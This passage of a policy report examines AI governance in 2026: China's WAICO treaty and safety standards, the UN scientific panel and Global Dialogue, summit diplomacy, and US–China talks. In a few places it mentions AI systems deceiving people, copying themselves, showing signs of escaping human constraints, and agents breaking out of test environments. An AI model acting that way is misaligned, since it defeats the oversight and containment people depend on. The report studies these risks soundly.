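The United States also kept up some of this work. In May 2026 its testing center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before launch. These steps suggest that the administration still has some interest in safety. But Brookings noted that the order rules out any licensing requirement and does not specify what officials should evaluate during those 30 days. The order also puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge, which suggests that the motive is national defense rather than the aims Biden's government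 endorsed in 2023.

The first reading better explains what happened to the declarations, and the second what happened to the work. Technical bodies can exchange methods without their leaders' attention. Officials updated the G7's reporting scheme only weeks before the 2026 G7 summit, for example, though the leaders' texts left it out. But officials cannot, on their own authority, require a company to hold back a dangerous model, and a norm about frontier risk was supposed to make that easier. At the New Delhi side meeting, Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggested that the United States had not taken that step because it relies on AI for competitive power and is therefore conflicted.

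The texts may also have changed because each summit's host writes the first draft. Sunak wanted a summit on safety, Macron wanted one that would help French and European industry, and India wanted one on development. If the first summit had been in New Delhi, the earliest declaration might have been about access to AI, and the later ones would probably not be described as a retreat.

In June 2026 Clement-Jones told the Lords that voluntary promises had clearly failed to hold governments or developers to account, and asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which it had signed nearly two years earlier. The minister, who had listed the summit series among the ways Britain works with other countries on AI, gave no date (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

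### Geneva in 2027

As of December 2026, the next summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition center in Geneva, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second restores the word "safe", which is missing from the New Delhi declaration, though "safe use" emphasizes the people who use a model rather than the company that builds it. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

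Switzerland has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, in charge of preparations. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no say over the agenda or the political outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Preparatory meetings are open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. On a visit to New Delhi in October, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to the benefits of AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The Geneva summit is therefore likely to keep the development agenda.

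Campaigners hope for a firmer outcome. At a workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, groups from five regions discussed what kind of accountability would make the summit's commitments meaningful. The Swiss government has so far said only that it wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the meeting. It has not announced plans to ask governments for the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

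## China's governance initiatives and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but it has also built its own series, which began with the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and continued at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July. Unlike the summits, this series has led to a treaty, which 29 countries signed in July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials often speak of public goods when they explain their aims. They nearly always mean AI itself, while the Chinese scientists at the IDAIS meetings meant protection from its dangers.

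### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

President Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad. A day earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Officials had presumably finished the text by then, but it clearly responds to the first American restrictions, imposed a year earlier. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and calls for open-source access to the technology.

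Safety takes up less of the text. The initiative says developers should ensure that "AI always remains under human control", and governments should set up a system of testing based on levels of risk. This is more direct about control than the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, which only listed "issues of control" among the dangers. But the initiative does not say who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that fails.

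The English text of the initiative never uses the phrase "public good". *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, nevertheless lists developing AI as a global public good among the initiative's principles. The label came later, but it fairly describes the equal access China was asking for.

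The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 came from the organizers of that year's conference and lists no signatory countries. It promises AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and on safety it singles out data security and privacy. Preventing a leak of medical records mainly protects the patients, so it is further from a global public good than preventing a pandemic.

In the same month, a group of Chinese scholars published *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. That September, Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists signed the IDAIS Venice statement, which also called AI safety a global public good. Chinese officials who wanted to use the term for safety therefore had two recent precedents from their own country.

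The Chinese government describes AI itself, rather than AI safety, as a potential public good. The first sentence of the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which the Shanghai conference issued in July 2025, calls AI a driver of industrial change that "can also be an international public good for the benefit of mankind". The plan also asks governments to assess risks and share information about threats, but it presents these as conditions for developing AI well.

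The plan says that AI "can" be a public good, and Premier Li Qiang said the same day that it "should" be one. A year later, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented WAICO as a step to "make" it one. None of these statements describes AI as already a public good. They promise to open it up, which a government can later reverse.

Xi changed the phrase slightly in his speech at the 2026 conference, saying that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). The plural "goods" refers to things that China supplies. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, cooperation centers with six regional groups, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning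 system that uses AI.

Few of these are public goods as economists define them. Course places are rivalrous, because a place taken by one official is unavailable to others. There will be about 1,000 places a year, or between seven and eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Storm warnings are non-rivalrous, but the warning system is a club good because China decides which 30 countries get it.

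China's open-weight models, which users have downloaded more than 10 billion times by Xinhua's count, are the closest thing to a true public good that it supplies. Anyone can take a copy without leaving less for others. But nobody can recall a dangerous model, so open release is hard to reconcile with the safety that the Venice scientists wanted.

Xi used the phrase in a similar way in May 2020, when he promised that a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine would become a "global public good". China later donated some doses but sold most of those it exported. Even a donated dose is a private good, because only one person can receive it. In Chinese diplomacy, the phrase seems to mean something useful that China provides to other countries on terms it sets.

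The Shanghai speech also echoed the other tradition behind the AI declarations, the common security of Palme's commission. Xi wanted AI to drive "shared prosperity and common security", and he opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". But in the same sentence he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. Like Gromyko in 2021, Xi used the language of common security mostly to ask the other side for restraint.

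### Who joined WAICO and who did not

Li proposed the organization at the 2025 conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Within a year China had an agreement ready, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. He later called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

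Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
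| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's people and territory. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40 percent by current figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

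Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted that the list included no major Western democracy. India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, wrote that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country had joined and that none was likely to. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were also missing in July, although all three belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony and, according to Xinhua, expressed confidence in WAICO, but Thailand had not signed by the end of the month.

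Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only four had signed by then: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. Kenya is the only one of the four in the international network of safety institutes. The membership matters for safety because, apart from China, WAICO includes almost none of the countries where companies build the most capable models. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) predicted that the international consensus on AI "will be forged" there, but on frontier AI that consensus would be between one producer, China, and its customers.

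Many governments evidently saw no need to decide immediately. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, and well over half of them represented governments or bodies that had not signed.

### What the agreement lets WAICO do

The fullest independent account of the founding agreement is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The agreement limits the organization to civilian AI, which excludes the weapons that *Common Security 2022* raises concerns about. Its four purposes are to make AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a "non-discriminatory environment", to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to deal with the risks together.

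Its functions lean heavily toward the first three. WAICO is to:

- run a platform that matches members who need AI products or services with members who can supply them
- help members build skills and institutions
- coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- promote joint research and open-source software
- support global governance of AI and keep it in line with the UN's work
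- cooperate with other international organizations

Nothing on this list involves WAICO testing models, inspecting developers or penalizing members that ignore a danger, so a country with an unsafe AI company could be a member in good standing. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue binding principles without another treaty. That would be a large step for a body whose stated task is to coordinate and build consensus, and the agreement, as he describes it, does not require WAICO to issue such principles.

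A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if only those 20 voted. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just under two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18. A proposal can therefore pass with the support of fewer than half of the members, but only if many stay away.

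The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, so WAICO may start work with three members. Two would make a quorum and could make decisions for every state that joined later. Magliveras warns that a single vote might be enough, but this would be possible only if the other member present abstained. He thinks China set the ratification threshold so low to get the organization running quickly, and that WAICO's future will be in doubt if few other signatories ratify.

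Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes and adds a cheaper one for the least developed. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. It may earn revenue from joint projects as well. A member can leave with a year's notice.

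Olson would probably have expected China to pay for much of this, since it gains the most from the organization's existence and most of the other members are far poorer. But AI companies could also contribute, and those that sell models to WAICO's members would have good reason to. The rule against distorting the organization's purposes offers limited protection because one of those purposes is to match buyers with sellers.

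Xinhua called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. It seems to be the first with its own treaty, but SESEC compares it to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2020, mostly by wealthy democracies, and now works through the OECD.

### What has happened since July

Most of the activity so far has been legal work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and counted 38 founding members, one more than in July. According to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), he also said that China would keep working to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, but he did not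 mention dangerous models.

Russia followed within two weeks. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had accepted the agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China. Once the ministry does, WAICO will need only one more country. In early December, WAICO still had no announced leader, budget or program of work.

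Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of member state Kazakhstan, wants an international network of AI schools and research centers under WAICO, according to Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026). The network would suit WAICO's mandate well, and some of what the schools taught might make AI safer. But Kazakhstan is asking for skills, as did most of the governments that wrote to the UN before its 2026 dialogue.

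WAICO still counts as some evidence under the behavior test. China took on costs by founding it, though modest ones for its economy, and officials openly trace it to the 2023 initiative. China moved from a statement of principles to a treaty in less than three years, while the summit series that began at Bletchley has yet to agree on a threshold. But China needed no outside pressure to follow through. The initiative called for an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries, and China wanted one in 2026 for the same reasons as in 2023. In addition, the part of the initiative that carried over into the treaty was the part about access.

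### Safety rules inside China

The Chinese government has acted on safety at home, where it needs no other country's consent. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, so they were not a response to it. A February 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A company's model must also decline at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

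The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". It also lists longer-term dangers that developers should pay attention to, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. Those are close to two of the red lines that the IDAIS scientists drew in Beijing a month later. The standard sets exact pass marks for refusing forbidden questions but none for these longer-term dangers.

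These rules are a real burden on Chinese companies, which must test and register a chatbot before the public can use it. They pass the first question of the behavior test more clearly than anything that followed Bletchley in Britain or the United States. They do badly on the fourth, because the Communist Party controlled what people could read long before chatbots existed. Still, the rules have made Chinese officials and companies used to having models examined before release, and the government could add biological weapons to those examinations if it grew more worried about them.

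There are signs of movement in that direction. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, gives much more space to loss of control and misuse for weapons than the first version did a year earlier, but it is guidance that companies may ignore. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks that sets "red lines" and, as early warnings, "yellow lines". The leading commercial developers have been slower. Zhipu apparently missed its Seoul deadline, and Chinese companies' domestic safety commitments are voluntary too.

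The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the safety institutes. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its arrival a "pivotal moment" for the country's governance of frontier AI and credited a group of prominent experts. One of the association's leading figures is Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, so the association is some of the better evidence that the scientists' dialogue reached official circles.

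The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas the British institute is part of a government department and has its own budget. The association can represent China at a summit, but it is less clear that it could tell Moonshot AI to delay a model. Singer and colleagues expected the association to face "substantial domestic challenges" as well as geopolitical ones.

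### November 2026

Two events in one month are harder to explain by censorship or diplomacy. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The promise partly revives an old plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025, when the government was more concerned with helping its companies catch up.

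In the same month, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

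The essay is important because of its audience. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership wants them to think. Foreign diplomats read it too, but a government that only wanted to impress them could do so more easily in English and in Shanghai. However, the essay is only a statement, and two months earlier the foreign ministry had dismissed American calls to slow down. Both positions can be sincere, because a government may believe that AI could escape control and also suspect that the rival urging it to slow down wants to keep a lead.

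Neither event yet shows that a declaration changed state behavior. Announcing a law commits a government to little until the law binds somebody, and there is no sign that officials cited any earlier declaration as their reason. A simpler explanation is that they were responding to the models themselves. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking out of test environments in other countries, and Chinese developers were close enough to the frontier to expect the same trouble.

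### The dispute over motives

Most Western analysts see China's initiatives as a bid for influence. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traced how the conference had grown along with China's ambitions since 2018. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, described a move from building infrastructure and writing technical standards to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. In a passage quoted by India's World, he connected this move to the American retreat from that field. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argued that cheap open-weight models support China's diplomacy. When that paper was published in August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of model performance, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, and cost much less to run than its American rivals. A ministry in Zambia or Indonesia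 that builds its services on Kimi has a reason to want China involved in writing international AI rules.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of Chinese rules and standards to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise costs for American companies. If Kenya, for example, required any AI system in its hospitals to meet a WAICO standard that closely followed Chinese testing rules, Moonshot would already have the paperwork, while OpenAI would have to start from the beginning. Wong and Fedasiuk are writing about American interests, and a Kenyan official might reply that Kenya wants cheaper models and more suppliers. SESEC is more guarded. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt China's.

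The same reading applies to export controls. China cannot make the United States sell it chips, but it can build a group of countries that agree in principle that export controls are unfair. Malaysia, one of the founders, hosts a large and growing number of data centers, so its view of American restrictions has some practical importance.

There is also evidence that China's concern is real. China called for human control in its first text, in 2023, before most governments took the subject seriously. Scientists who worry about the issue have briefed Chinese leaders, and the guidance on loss of control has become more detailed with each version, though it would do little for China's standing in Africa. State media, by contrast, present the Shanghai speech mainly as an offer to the Global South. Even China Today, which lists human control among Xi's four points, gives it half a sentence.

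A wish for influence explains WAICO almost completely. Its members, functions and timing would look much the same if nobody in Beijing had ever worried about losing control of a model. That wish does not explain the *Qiushi* essay. Concern about safety explains the essay and perhaps the coming law, but it would have produced a different organization, one with some way of finding out what its members' developers were doing. China's leaders could easily have both motives, with different ministries acting on each.

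China's promise to share AI with the world would conflict with safety if a Chinese company were about to release an open-weight model as capable as the best American ones, and tests showed that it gave real help to someone making a virus. Releasing the model would keep the promise and win more users for Chinese technology. Holding it back would protect everyone, including the 37 other members of WAICO, but disappoint many of those members. At the 2026 conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models. Asia Society thought the agreement on openness might be less durable than they believed, because Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. Beijing published draft controls that October.

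China could hold back such a model either to protect the public or to keep it from rivals. If the reason were safety, officials would presumably stop the release inside China too. The promised law could require that by making developers test for dangerous abilities before they publish a model's parameters, with a pass mark as exact as the one for forbidden questions.

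## The United Nations resolutions, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2024 the United States and China each brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, and each supported the other's. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

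### The two resolutions of 2024

The American resolution came first, on 21 March 2024. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", combined the Biden administration's interest in safety with most members' interest in development. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports the American representative's argument that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, and UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states backed it.

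The UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July, also without a vote. Governments resolved to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. They encouraged richer members to train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owners free to refuse. They also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", similar to wording in the WAICO treaty two years later. The text mentions "potential risks and challenges" but no particular disaster, and the only public goods it mentions are "digital public goods", which also appear in the Paris statement.

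ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reported that the resolution had over 140 sponsors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, then strongly criticized a ten-day-old US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Washington could support the resolution and keep the proposal because the two did not conflict.

### From a recommendation to two institutions

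The UN's clearest use of the public-good argument came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the group described pooling scientific knowledge about AI as an investment in a global public good. It called for a scientific panel like those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Governments committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broad UN declaration called the Pact for the Future.

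After months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They review existing research but do no testing, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

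Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese. Its members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

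### How Washington's position changed

| Date | Matter before the Assembly | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | Capacity-building | Adopted without a vote | In favor |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against |

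The third row is surprising because Donald Trump had been back in office for seven months. American diplomats let the AI text through, but they did object to another item that day. The UN's account of the meeting shows that they forced a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

Four weeks later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The US government stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. But Trump had just told the Assembly that the UN could play a "constructive" role in some projects, and American diplomats said they would cooperate with "like-minded nations", according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised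 AI rulebook*.

In February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN, and told the organization not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's ties to a state-owned bank, and Tunisia also abstained. The other 72 member states had no recorded position.

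The American objection makes more sense for the Dialogue than for the panel, which may not prescribe policy and so can hardly regulate anyone. The Assembly told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), written for a research center at New York University, goes much further. It proposes using the first two sessions to prepare a framework with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common way of evaluating frontier models and thresholds for disclosure. The EU's enlargement also began with a loose text, so an official who wants no such framework has good reason to object early.

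This was also an opportunity for rhetorical entrapment, since the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first AI resolution less than two years before. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, and Mexico said they regretted the vote, but the UN's account does not record anyone reminding the United States of that resolution. Judging by the Paris summit, a reminder would not have helped.

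### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, with a fuller one due in 2027. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers jobs, health, human rights and the environment as well as safety. On safety, the members found that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. They also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Bengio said in the UN's press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

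The panel's more distinctive findings concern countries that build little AI. In one study it cites, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, changed antibiotics to insecticides in a message telling patients what they had received intravenously. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A safeguard that works in English may therefore fail in Tigrinya, and a developer that tests only in English will not detect the failure.

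An annual report will struggle to keep up with the technology. The panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which would mean a three- to eightfold increase between reports. The members can issue briefs in between, and have mentioned child safety and the environment as likely subjects.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence, according to Brookings, although the report comes close to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. Guterres still tried to use the findings to put pressure on governments. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the launch (UN News, 2026). That would make it harder for a government to plead ignorance after a disaster. But a government that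 ignores the report breaks no promise, so a critic has a much weaker case than Hungary had when it quoted France's words about membership.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July at the Palexpo center in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, the Dialogue included many governments that had never had a place at a summit on frontier AI.

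The meeting was not designed to negotiate anything, and its main written result is a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records what participants discussed and where they seemed to agree. Recurring themes were human rights, the protection of children, gaps between countries and the need for cooperation. Participants called for investment in computing power and skills, so that developing countries can shape AI as well as use it. These priorities are close to those of New Delhi and WAICO, with more attention to rights.

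The summary contains appeals for money but no mechanism for raising it. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". At a Brookings discussion later in July, some participants saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others thought the talks had stayed abstract.

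The United States did send a White House adviser five months after voting against the panel, though its delegation was smaller than its importance in AI would suggest.

### Security without the military

The Assembly limited both bodies to the "non-military domain", and the limit became stricter as governments negotiated. In the June 2025 draft, it applied only to the resolution, which "focuses on" civilian AI (UN, 2025). By July, governments had extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue (UN, 2025), and the final text kept that wording. Without it, the panel might have chosen to cover military risks.

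The panel has followed the rule closely. Its report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. If a new model could find flaws in a power grid's software, the panel could assess the risk that criminals would use it to cause a blackout, but an army's plans to do the same would be outside its mandate.

Common security, as Palme's commission meant it, concerns what rivals fear from each other's armed forces. The UN bodies can deal with accidents and crime, where governments have a common enemy or none, but they are not allowed to discuss military uses of AI, which most worry a government about its rival. Their work therefore fits the language of shared risk and public goods much better than that of common security.

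There are practical reasons for the limit. CSIS saw it as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums, and the Assembly does vote on autonomous weapons and nuclear command elsewhere. A mandate that covered military AI would also have been much less likely to pass without a vote. Guterres evidently found the limit inconvenient, because he used his opening speech in Geneva to call again for controls on autonomous weapons.

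### A public good that already existed?

The best argument for the panel is that it supplies the part of AI safety that is most plainly a public good. Its report is as freely available as the International AI Safety Report and does not explain how to build a better model, so it avoids the safety-capability paradox. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the UN to treat safety as "a shared scientific project rather than a private assurance exercise". When the Assembly created the panel, the EU similarly said it would foster "shared knowledge", particularly for developing countries.

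The companies that develop frontier models still hold the most valuable knowledge about them. The panel has pointed out this gap in public knowledge, but it cannot compel the companies to disclose what they know, so it makes a public good out of what others have already published.

The objection that the panel duplicates existing work is also serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the same scientist, had come out five months earlier. The panel cites that report for its central point, that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. In Hirshleifer's terms, a summary of research is close to a best-shot good, because once one good summary exists, a second adds only what the first lacks. The Dialogue has a similar problem. In July 2025 the UN's telecommunications agency had held an AI governance dialogue in Geneva with around 170 countries represented. The *2025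 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) lists ten points, including capacity-building, inclusion and compatible rules, which all came up again a year later.

The second summary mostly adds legitimacy. Britain runs the first report, while the General Assembly appointed the panel, whose members come from every region. A government that suspects a British project of serving British interests may trust the panel's findings more. That trust matters because officials must believe evidence before they will act on it. It depends on the panel staying independent, and governments are watching the panel. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), told the co-chairs in June to keep the work "firmly anchored" in the mandate that states had agreed.

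Governments have paid little for the panel or the Dialogue. The Assembly told Guterres to support both "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. In its report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for their donations and says it could not have done its work without them. Neither of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, is among the donors. The United States opposes the panel, but China voted for it and urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue". Olson would have expected China to leave the contributions to others, although the sums must be trivial for a country of its size.

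The UN process therefore does poorly on the first question of the behavior test, cost. It does better on citation, because the Assembly named the Global Digital Compact as its reason for creating both bodies, and the Compact took up the advisory body's proposals. This is a rare documented link between a text about a public good and an institution that supplies some of it. The United States dropped its support after its change of government, but its allies kept theirs despite Washington's opposition, for which they deserve some credit. Much of China's support has a simpler explanation. CSIS argued that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence, and a panel without powers puts no Chinese developer at risk.

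The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the last one the Assembly has scheduled. The panel's members serve until February 2029. Governments may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel when they review the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. By then they will have the panel's first full report, and they will have to decide whether to keep funding the panel through donations.

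## The US–China agreements of 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement between those two governments could do more for safety than a declaration by a hundred others. The two governments have reached two documented understandings on AI, one in 2024 on nuclear weapons and one in September 2026 on incidents. American officials say they reached a third, on military decisions, in November 2026. None is a treaty, and the published text of each is at most a few sentences long.

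### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side.

The two governments seem to have come to discuss different things. The Americans wanted to talk about risk, and said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and said that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement. In August they said they would hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not done so when Biden left office.

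Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also said that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly, a standard too vague to establish that either country had violated it.

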